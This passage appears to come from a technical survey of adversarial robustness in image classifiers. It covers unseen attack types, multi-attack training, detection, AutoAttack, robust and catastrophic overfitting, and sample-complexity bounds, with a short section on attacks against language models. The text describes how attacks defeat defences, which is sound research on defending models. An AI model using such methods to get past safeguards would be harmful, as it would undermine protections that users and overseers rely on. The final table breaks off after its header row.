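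All of these results give a perturbed input the label of the original input. That label is wrong when a change within ε alters the true class, as in the human tests on MNIST. For some images, no label is clearly right. Diochnos and colleagues mention images designed to fool people who have little time to look, for which "I do not know" is a plausible answer, though only a classifier with a reject option can give it.

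### Shifts that move some inputs farther

One could set a stronger requirement than low robust error by using a Wasserstein distance that limits an average of the movement instead of its maximum. With a limit of 0.5 on the average distance, a shift may leave 90 percent of inputs in place and move the other 10 percent by 5. A classifier with no robust error at 0.5 could mislabel every input that moved. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that the worst expected loss under such an average limit is at least as high as the adversarial loss for the same ε.

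A weaker guarantee is still possible. If a shift moves inputs by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move farther than R. For any radius R, it follows that

$$\text{error after the shift}\;\le\;\text{robust error at distance }R+\frac{\mu}{R}$$

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound of this form. If the average movement is 0.05 and the robust error at distance 0.5 is 30 percent, the error after the shift is at most 40 percent. Increasing R reduces the second term but increases the first, so the best R depends on how quickly robust error rises with distance.

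Neither bound is much use for natural shifts. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles differ in most of their pixels, often by large amounts, so the second is far outside any perturbation set that researchers train on. For the same reason, a network can meet the guarantee and still lose accuracy in fog and low contrast, as adversarially trained networks did.

### When the attack is of another kind

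Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the changes a network was trained to resist. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that attackers are unlikely to use only small ℓp changes (changes that are small in a distance such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞) and will adapt their methods over time. The spammers who padded their messages with innocent words weren't trying to keep the change small, because they only needed readers to still understand the message.

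Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how far protection extends beyond the training attack. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, then tested them on the same attack and three others: ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a spatial attack that slightly displaces pixels, and a colour attack. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of images that the network labels correctly under all four attacks.

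| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Spatial | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attacks | 91.2 | 69.7 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 attacks plus a penalty on score changes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 48.2 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuning until all four were included | 83.6 | 66.2 | 37.8 | 57.5 | 69.3 | 36.0 |

The first network resists the attack it was trained on about as well as the others, but fails on nearly every image under the spatial attack. Training on ℓ∞ changes gives a similar result. In a wider comparison with 12 attacks, an ℓ∞-trained network had 51.0 percent accuracy against ℓ∞ changes and 59.4 percent against ℓ2 changes, but 20.6 percent against a pixelation attack and 6.3 percent against the spatial one. It labelled only 1.3 percent of images correctly under all 12.

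The penalty in the second row comes from a theorem about a network's output scores. The difference between the network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize the network during training when the known attack moves its scores far from their clean values. This lowers only one of the two distances, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain against unseen attacks. The measured gain was still large for the spatial attack, though clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points and training took about twice as long. The gain was much smaller over the full range of attacks. In the 12-attack comparison, a penalty with half the weight raised the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under all 12 attacks from 0.1 to 5.9 percent.

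Even among ℓp attacks, the best model for one distance is often not the best for another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) scored 30 published robust models by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best real model on each image. Of the eight CIFAR-10 models that ranked highest under ℓ∞, only one was also in the top eight under ℓ1 (which adds up the sizes of all changes) or ℓ0 (which counts the changed values). These scores depend on which models are compared, so they show relative rank, not how safe any model is. Rankings can also change within one distance, as some models that lead at the usual budget fall behind at larger ones.

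Robustness to one kind of change sometimes transfers well to others. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks then handled patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. The patterns are large, easily visible changes, but six people still named the objects correctly more than 93 percent of the time at every opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best models in the comparison mislabelled about 13 percent of the images that people labelled correctly.

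### Training on several kinds of change

If attackers can make several kinds of change, the perturbation set can include all of them. The three implications then hold for the larger set, but low robust error becomes harder to reach. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, a network trained from scratch on whichever of the four attacks was worst for each image reached 37.4 percent accuracy under all four and 84.3 percent on clean images. Training took 61 hours, compared with under 9 hours for the network trained on ℓ2 attacks alone.

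*TaFD* (2026) explains geometrically why robustness to small ℓ2 changes can conflict with robustness to colour changes. The argument treats the network as linear around an image, with gradient g, and assumes that reliable classification requires g·u = C, where u is the direction that matters for the task. Small ℓ2 changes do the least damage when g is as short as possible, which happens when it points along u. Complete resistance to colour changes requires g to be perpendicular to every colour direction. For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), with colour as the first coordinate. Without the colour requirement, the shortest g has length C. With it, g must be (0, 1.25C), so an ℓ2 attack of the same size moves the score 25 percent farther. The conflict disappears if u has no colour component, and the argument does not account for the curvature of real networks.

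In the same paper's tests on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, one competing method had only 1.3 percent accuracy against a colour attack and 5.4 percent against a spatial one, even though it was trained on all the attack types. The exact figures warrant some caution because the developers of a rival method ran the comparison.

A network can also contain separate parts for separate attacks. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a network with a router that sends each image to one of several specialized components. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, it correctly labelled 18.2 percent of CIFAR-100 images and 39.7 percent of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which was 2.4 and 2.1 points better than the strongest alternative. An attacker may be able to steer an image to a component that is vulnerable to the attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude components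 that do very badly against any of the three attacks.

Accuracy drops further as the list of attacks grows. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

It may be more realistic to update a network when a new attack appears. Dai and colleagues use a definition from earlier work that sets a strict limit on the loss for attacks known for some time and a looser limit during a grace period after an attack is discovered. But updating a network for a new attack can make it less robust to earlier ones. Fine-tuning the ℓ2-trained network on the spatial attack alone raised its accuracy against that attack from 2.1 to 54.5 percent but lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7 to 45.5 percent. With the penalty on score changes in both stages, ℓ2 accuracy fell only to 62.2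 percent.

### When detection is enough

At the same ε, correct prediction is a stronger requirement than detection, but with unlimited computing time the advantage is only a factor of two in distance. A reject option also doesn't remove the trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation. Tramèr points out that proofs of this trade-off carry over to detectors, since a detector that avoided it could be turned into a classifier that did too. In practice, computing time is limited, but a certified classifier avoids the slow search for a nearby input with a different label, because the detector can reject any input for which the certificate fails. Certificates also fail on some safe inputs, so this faster detector rejects more than it needs to.

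Whether detection is enough depends mostly on what happens after a rejection. A service that screens uploaded images can hold a doubtful image until a person reviews it. If a wrong decision costs 50 times as much as a review, it makes sense to refer any image with more than a 2 percent chance of error. The main limit is how many images people can review. At 100,000 uploads a day, a detector that rejects 5 percent of clean images sends 5,000 to review, while the certified detector that rejected 58.5 percent at the usual ℓ2 budget would send 58,500. An attacker can add to the load by uploading images that the detector rejects, but those images stay unpublished until someone reviews them.

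A self-driving car has little time to act after its detector rejects an input. It can ignore one camera frame and use the next, but an altered road sign stays in view, and the car must soon brake, continue or hand over control. Each of these can be dangerous. Robust error with detection does not count rejecting an attacked input as an error, so a detector with a perfect score may still let an attacker stop the car at a chosen moment. The car therefore needs a correct prediction, or a fallback that is safe however often an attacker triggers it. Other sensors may provide such a fallback if the same attack does not affect them.

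### Language models

Language models need replacements for both the distance and the label. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so limiting the number of edits does not guarantee that the correct response stays the same. The perturbation set could instead contain all rewordings with the same meaning, or any text an attacker might write. A request also has many acceptable answers, so a judgement of whether the response is acceptable replaces the comparison with one label. Robust error is then the share of requests for which at least one permitted version leads to an unacceptable response. Refusing a harmless request corresponds to rejecting a clean input, but refusal is often the correct response to a harmful request. Nobody can search such a set completely, so low error on known attacks does not establish low error on new ones. The image experiments suggest that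 adversarial training may protect unevenly against unseen attack types, but they cannot settle the question for text. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, work by Howe and colleagues found that larger language models are not consistently more robust and that, at a fixed model size, additional computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders. The same work found that defences improve more favourably with scale in larger models, which might eventually give defenders the advantage.

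## The gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy

An adversarially trained network can resist attacks on nearly every training image and still fail on half of new ones. This gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images, and its measured size depends on the attack used.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed. A certificate proves that no permitted change to an image alters the network's answer, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. If 50 of 100 test images are still classified correctly under attack and 30 of those have certificates, the true robust accuracy is between 30 and 50 percent. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) notes that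 certification doesn't always scale to large networks and that the more tractable methods give looser guarantees. Most published figures for large networks come from attacks.

A weak attack can also change which of two models looks more robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares a new training method with an earlier one on CIFAR-10. Against PGD with 50 steps, the earlier method had 56.0 percent robust accuracy and the new one had 54.6 percent. Against the stronger AutoAttack, the earlier method had 50.0 percent and the new one had 50.5 percent.

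A measured gap can be too large or too small, because an attack overestimates robust accuracy on both training and test images. If an attack gives 95 percent on training images and 50 percent on test images, the measured gap is 45 points. The real gap is 42 points if the true values are 90 and 48 percent, but 49 points if they are 94 and 45 percent.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a badly tuned attack can't inflate the results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four parts:

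- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size along the way.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way with a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so the attack still works on networks whose extreme confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
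- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients can't stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Some networks resist one attack almost completely but fail against another. Even attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a network on 45 of 100 images, and they share 40 of those images, together they fool it on 50.

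AutoAttack is criticised mainly for not adapting to the defence. A network can withstand its four attacks and still fail against one designed for that network's weaknesses. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists, next to the AutoAttack result, the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. That paper addresses the problem by having a program assemble the set of attacks.

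### Early measurements

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network had close to 100 percent robust accuracy on its training images but 45.8 percent on test images. In lecture notes from 2018, Mądry and colleagues contrast this result with MNIST, where robustness carried over well to test images. They ask what could explain the difference, since the same method had solved the training problem on both datasets.

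The same CIFAR-10 network had a much smaller standard generalization gap, about 13 percentage points compared with a robust gap of about 54. A network with almost no robust error on its training images also has almost no standard error on them, so each gap roughly equals the corresponding test error.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attributed the difficulty at least partly to robust learning needing more data than standard learning. They proved this greater need for a simple data model and supported it with experiments on common image datasets. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways and found robust generalization gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks had 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images against ten-step PGD, but none exceeded 65 percent on the test images.

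### Robust overfitting

The gap grows during training, and after a certain point it grows because robustness on new images gets worse. Rice and colleagues tracked this on four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They started with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150.

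On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first learning rate reduction. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling to nearly zero. Rice and colleagues named this rise robust overfitting. The table gives test errors in percent at the epoch with the lowest robust test error and at the end of training. The final errors are averages over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

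| Data and distance | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Standard error, best epoch | Standard error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
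| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, standard error (the error on unmodified images) fell slightly while robust error rose. The increase in robust error on ImageNet looks large but is less certain, because Rice and colleagues measured it by continuing to train networks that others had released, and the ℓ∞ network's robust error had a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs.

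In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits every training image, so engineers commonly train for as long as they can. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with almost no training errors mislabels only about 4 percent of test images (Tian, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*).

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lowered the rate in many small steps, linearly, or along a cosine curve, and schedules that raised it and then lowered it. The error curves became smoother, but robust test error still rose eventually, and none of these schedules got it as low as the abrupt schedule did at its best epoch. On SVHN, where the initial rate was only 0.01, robust test error began to rise before the rate was first lowered.

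Larger networks did not prevent it either. Widening a network eventually lowered its robust test error, both at the best epoch and at the end of training, but the two errors still differed greatly at every width. Longer training and larger networks both let a model fit its training data more closely, but here they had opposite effects on robust test error.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from its best epoch. Choosing that epoch with the test images would make the result look better than it is, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for the choice. The selected network had 46.9 percent robust test error, nearly the same as the 46.7 percent of the epoch that was actually best. (They used a smaller network here than for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ result above.)

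They compared this with several standard methods for reducing overfitting. Two penalize large weights, using the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1) or of their squares (ℓ2). Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. A semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Method | Robust test error at end (%) | Lowest during training (%) |
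|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1 | 40.2 |

No other method, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping. Only combining early stopping with the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone. The 40.2 percent robust error is somewhat optimistic because it is the lowest value on the test set, and robust error with this method varied by more than 4 points between late epochs.

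Early stopping also changed how researchers judged new training methods. TRADES, which balances standard and robust error, had a reported robust test error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. Much of that apparent advantage came from stopping early. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, its robust test error rose to 50.6 percent. With the same network design and attack, plain adversarial training had 42.3 percent error at its best epoch.

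### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training while still resisting the one-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this immediately. Robust overfitting, by contrast, appears only on new images and affects robustness to the same attack used in training.

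One-step training can collapse, and robust test error can rise after the best epoch, but these two problems can occur separately. Rice and colleagues found that one-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed with a step size of 10/255 but not with 7/255. With the smaller step size, robust test error still rose from 53.7 percent at the best epoch to 59.8 percent at the end of training.

Pan examines the collapse more closely than ordinary training logs, which record results once per epoch. In one run of one-step training, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 percent within a single epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 percent. The one-step attack had also stopped pointing in a useful direction, as the cosine between its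 direction and that of PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Pan describes the collapse as a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. A running average of the weights, which changes slowly because each update contributes only 0.05 percent to it, kept 44 to 46 percent accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, measuring the training loss and robustness along the way. The loss changed by at most 7.5 percent, while accuracy against PGD lost 69 to 77 percent of its value. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to push the weights back.

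This account is compatible with the older explanation that the one-step attack stops working. Pan's measurements use the loss under that attack, which can stay level because the attack no longer finds harmful changes. The loss under a stronger attack would presumably have risen. Even a short multi-step attack could fail against the collapsed network. Its robust accuracy was up to 86 percent under three-step PGD, but it misclassified most images under ten-step PGD.

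Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying one-step method collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10 without resets, but in none of four runs with them. Average accuracy against AutoAttack in those four runs was 50.45 percent, about the same as for a multi-step method that also averages weights. But only one of the four runs needed any resets, and Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53 percent. The result also depends on when the reset happens. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.94 percent instead of 50.61. The remedy does not work for the simplest form of one-step training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

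### Memorized noise

Researchers agree less about what causes robust overfitting. Tian notes that in one explanation the cause is training on examples with a high loss under attack, while in another it is training on examples with a low loss. Remedies based on these and other explanations reduce robust test error by only a few points, which may mean there are several causes.

One explanation is that the network memorizes images it cannot learn in a way that generalizes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that hard examples become harder to learn as the perturbation budget grows, and that adversarial training fits them mainly by memorization. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for such images in the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained 60 models of each network design, using six methods with ten random starts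 each, and took each model at its most robust epoch. With ResNet-18, all 60 models failed on the same 5,217 images. With the larger WRN-34-10, the number of images that every model failed on fell to 1,559. Larger networks can learn many of the hard images, so most of these images are not simply corrupted or mislabelled.

If training continues, the network has to fit these images. Lee and Chung analyse a small network whose training images each contain a useful signal in one patch and random noise in the others. In a few images, the signal is one the network cannot represent. They prove that confident labels on those images make the network memorize the noise, and that this noise eventually overpowers the signal learned from the other images. The network can then no longer classify test images that it could previously classify under attack.

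An experiment with teacher networks supports this account. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher. A teacher saved at its best epoch reduced robust overfitting in the student, but one saved at the end of training made it worse. The theory predicts this difference if the late teacher is more confident about the hard images. However, it assumes that there are very few such images and that their number grows at most logarithmically with the input dimension, whereas the experiments found thousands. The proof shows that memorized noise can destroy robustness, but not how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 it causes.

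### Perturbed images that become harder to learn

Adversarial training also changes its own training data, because each weight update changes the attack. Tian tested whether the altered images become harder to learn:

1. Stop adversarial training after a chosen number of epochs and keep the network.
2. Attack every training and test image with PGD against this network, and save the results.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, without any further attacks.
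4. Measure its error on the altered test images.

Every new network fitted its CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but the test errors differed widely.

| Network used for the attack | Test error of the new network (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 4.13 |
| Untrained | 6.06 |
| After 80 epochs of adversarial training | 11.38 |
| After 200 epochs | 24.89 |

None of the altered images lies more than 8/255 from its original, yet the last set led to six times as many errors as the clean images. Tian explains the increase by the attack's local dispersion. If Q(x, y) is the altered version of an image x with label y, and ρ and ρ′ are two small random changes, the local dispersion is

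$$\gamma(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q(x+\rho,y)-Q(x+\rho',y)\big\|_2^2$$

When this number is large, the attack perturbs nearly identical images in different directions. A pattern that the new network learns from an altered training image may be absent from the altered version of a very similar test image. Tian proves an upper bound on the generalization gap that grows with the average dispersion, and the gap and the dispersion changed in similar ways during adversarial training.

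The new networks' generalization gap also tracked the robust generalization gap of the networks under attack, including when Tian varied the penalty on large weights. This doesn't establish which causes which, since a network that has already overfitted may produce more erratic attacks. Even the last error of 24.89 percent is far below the robust test error of about 50 percent that is typical after full adversarial training, so the altered data alone are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

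### Stability and the sign function

Another approach uses algorithmic stability. Training is stable if replacing any one training example hardly changes the trained network's loss on any input. In that case, the network cannot have memorized much, and its average generalization gap must be small.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, show that stability depends on how sensitive the attack is to the network's weights. Let π(x; y, w) be the altered version of x when the weights are w. They define the attack's expansiveness as

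$$q_c=\sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|w-w'\|>c}\frac{\|\pi(x;y,w)-\pi(x;y,w')\|}{\|w-w'\|}$$

A high value means that a small change in the weights can produce a very different attack. For n training examples, T updates and a constant a that depends on the smoothness of the loss, their main bound on the gap contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T}(2+a\,q_c)^t$$

so a more expansive training attack gives a larger bound.

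PGD is very expansive because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. A gradient of 0.001 moves a colour value up by a full step, and a gradient of −0.001 moves it down by the same amount. Tian and Mao replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(γg), where g is the gradient. The same two gradients then move the value by only about 1 percent of a step when γ = 10, but by almost a full step when γ = 100,000.

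On CIFAR-10, the generalization gaps shrank as γ decreased. Training with γ = 100,000 led to robust overfitting, while γ = 10 did not. But the smoother attack was also weaker, and networks trained against it remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images. Part of the smaller gap therefore came from lower training robustness, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expansiveness from that of attack strength.

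The formula's last term at least doubles with every update, so after the tens of thousands of updates in a normal training run, the bound is much too large to predict a real gap. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not explain poor generalization. For networks tested against ordinary PGD, their bound does not shrink to zero as the number of training examples grows, but the actual gap still might.

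### The optimizer's preference for certain solutions

Many weight settings can fit the same training data, and the training algorithm determines which one the network learns. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient descent can favour the wrong kind of solution for resisting an ℓ∞ attack.

The problem is easiest to see in a linear classifier. The most an ℓ∞ attack can shift the score is proportional to the ℓ1 length of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), but gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest ℓ2 length among those that fit the training data robustly. For example, with 3,072 inputs, a weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 has an ℓ1 length of 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and √3072, or about 55, if all the weights are equal. Minimizing ℓ2 length doesn't favor either vector,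 but an attack of the same size can shift the second classifier's score about 55 times as far.

Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, instead tends towards a small ℓ1 length. Gradient descent does the same if each weight is written as a difference of two squares, u² − v², even though the possible classifiers are exactly the same. In simulations with 512 inputs, all three approaches had similar generalization gaps without attacks. Under attack, with few training examples, plain gradient descent had a robust generalization gap over 20 points larger than the other two.

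The theory favours a small ℓ2 length over a small ℓ1 length, even under ℓ∞ attacks, when most inputs matter for the label but each example has only a few nonzero inputs. The choice between the two does not matter at the largest budget for which a linear classifier can still fit all the training data robustly, because every method then finds the same solution.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 training images and a budget of 0.2. A version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient reached a robust test accuracy 4.11 points higher than ordinary gradient descent did, although both reached 100 percent on the training images. It also avoided robust overfitting. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, ordinary gradient descent did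 better. The choice of algorithm affects robustness, but the linear theory does not predict which algorithm will suit a realistic network.

### Flatness and margin

According to two older ideas, a trained network generalizes better if its loss is flat, meaning that small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, or if it has a large margin between the correct class and the next most likely one. Kim and colleagues tested how well measures of such properties predict the robust generalization gap on their 1,344 networks. They compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if a measure ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, −1 if in reverse order and around 0 if there is no relation.

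Flatness predicted the gap poorly. A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, had a coefficient of −0.07 on clean training images and −0.22 on attacked ones. Among networks trained without early stopping that fitted the attacked training images well, the sharper ones had smaller gaps. One flatness measure reached 0.59 in the expected direction, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to the measure separating robust networks from non-robust ones. Methods that flatten the loss during training may still improve robustness, because a measure that predicts the gap poorly across many networks can be a useful training target.

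Margins on attacked training images had a coefficient of 0.79, so networks with larger margins tended to have larger gaps. This partly follows from the definition of the gap, because raising these margins raises robust training accuracy, and the gap grows unless robust test accuracy rises with it. Robust test accuracy was highest when the average cross-entropy on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0. This finding is more informative, as it suggests that lowering the loss below that range may do more harm than good, which agrees with the success of early stopping.

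The most consistent measure was the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Networks with longer gradients tended to have smaller gaps, with a coefficient of −0.42 overall and −0.35 among networks with similar losses on attacked training images. The same pattern appeared in more than 100 published models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A long gradient usually means that small changes to an image have a large effect, so a smaller gap here does not necessarily mean a more robust network. Kim and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD to save computation, and a stronger attack might change some of these relations.

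### When overfitting is harmless

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data, at least in theory. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Earlier proofs covered linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) extends them to a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to set the weight of each patch.

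In their model, one patch of every image contains a signal of length ‖μ‖ that determines the class, and the other patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. An attacker can move each patch by up to τ. The main condition is that the number of training images N, multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/(σ√d), is large enough. Training then reaches almost zero robust loss, and the robust test error is at most

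$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant C. The attack in effect subtracts τ from the signal. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent is a quarter as large as without an attack, so a bound of one error in 100 million becomes one in 100.

The attack budget τ also affects what the transformer learns. When τ is small compared with the signal, training is much the same as it would be without attacks, and attention learns to favour the signal patch. When τ is larger but still below the length of the signal, the attack cancels the updates to the attention weights, so the transformer gives every patch nearly equal weight and behaves like a linear classifier. It can still generalize, but the theorem requires a stronger signal or more images.

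Lee and Chung's model also separates signal from noise, but overfitting is harmful there because the network cannot use the signal in some images. In the transformer model, the network can use the signal in every image, so it can fit the last few images without relying on noise. CIFAR-10 probably doesn't meet this condition for most networks, since Lee and Chung found images that even their largest networks consistently failed to learn.

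## Why robust learning can need more data and larger models

A better training method might correct memorized noise or a poor choice of optimizer, but a training set may contain too little information for any method to produce a robust classifier. In the simple data model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), this happens even when a single example is enough for low standard error.

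### The Gaussian model

Each example in their model has the label y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability, and the input

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is a vector of d numbers unknown to the learner, g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. The two classes form round clouds centred at θ and −θ. The Euclidean length of θ is about √d, which is the length it would have if every entry were 1 or −1.

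Suppose σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough, with high probability, for a standard error of at most 1 percent. Low robust error against ℓ∞ changes of up to ε takes far more data. If the entries of θ are random standard normal numbers and the number of examples satisfies

$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of one half, so with this little data an algorithm can do hardly any better than ignoring the input. About ε²√d examples, times another constant, are enough for a robust error of at most 1 percent when ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. The data requirement for robust learning therefore grows as the square root of the dimension, up to a logarithm.

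The lower bound holds for any type of model and any amount of computing time, but it covers only labelled examples from this one family of distributions. Bounds that hold for every distribution need other arguments. In practice, unlabelled or generated images can supply some of the missing information.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof works out what n examples reveal about θ and then gives the attacker a way to cancel it.

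1. Let z̄ be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. By Bayes' rule, the remaining uncertainty about θ is a Gaussian cloud centred at μ = z̄·n/(n + σ²).
2. As far as any learner can tell, a new input with label +1 therefore comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at μ. An input with label −1 comes from a cloud of the same shape centred at −μ.
3. The attacker subtracts μ from every input labelled +1 and adds μ to every input labelled −1. Both clouds are now centred at zero and identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
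4. The budget permits this attack if no entry of μ is larger than ε. The entries have a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such entries is at most about √(2 log d) times that. Because σ² is of order √d, the largest entry stays below ε until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d.

The same change works on every input of a class and against every classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm. An attacker who can only shift the average of each class, without choosing a change for each input, does equally well, which means the lower bound also applies to this kind of distribution shift.

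Before the simplifications in step 4, the bound on expected robust error is

$$\frac12\,\Pr_{v}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon\Big]$$

where v is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. With 100 million dimensions, σ = 65 and ε = 0.5, a classifier built from one example typically has a standard error of about 0.9 percent. Yet with 25 examples, no algorithm can have an expected robust error below 49.6 percent.

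### Averaging one, four and ten examples

The effect is also visible in far fewer dimensions if we look at one particular algorithm. The classifier that Schmidt and colleagues use for their upper bounds averages the training examples, w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n, and answers with the sign of w·x. For an input with label +1, the score w·x has mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and an ℓ∞ attack can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. The robust error is therefore

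$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

and setting ε to zero gives the standard error. The table shows typical values for d = 10,000, entries of θ equal to 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5.

| Examples | Mean score | Standard deviation of the score | Shift by the attacker | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
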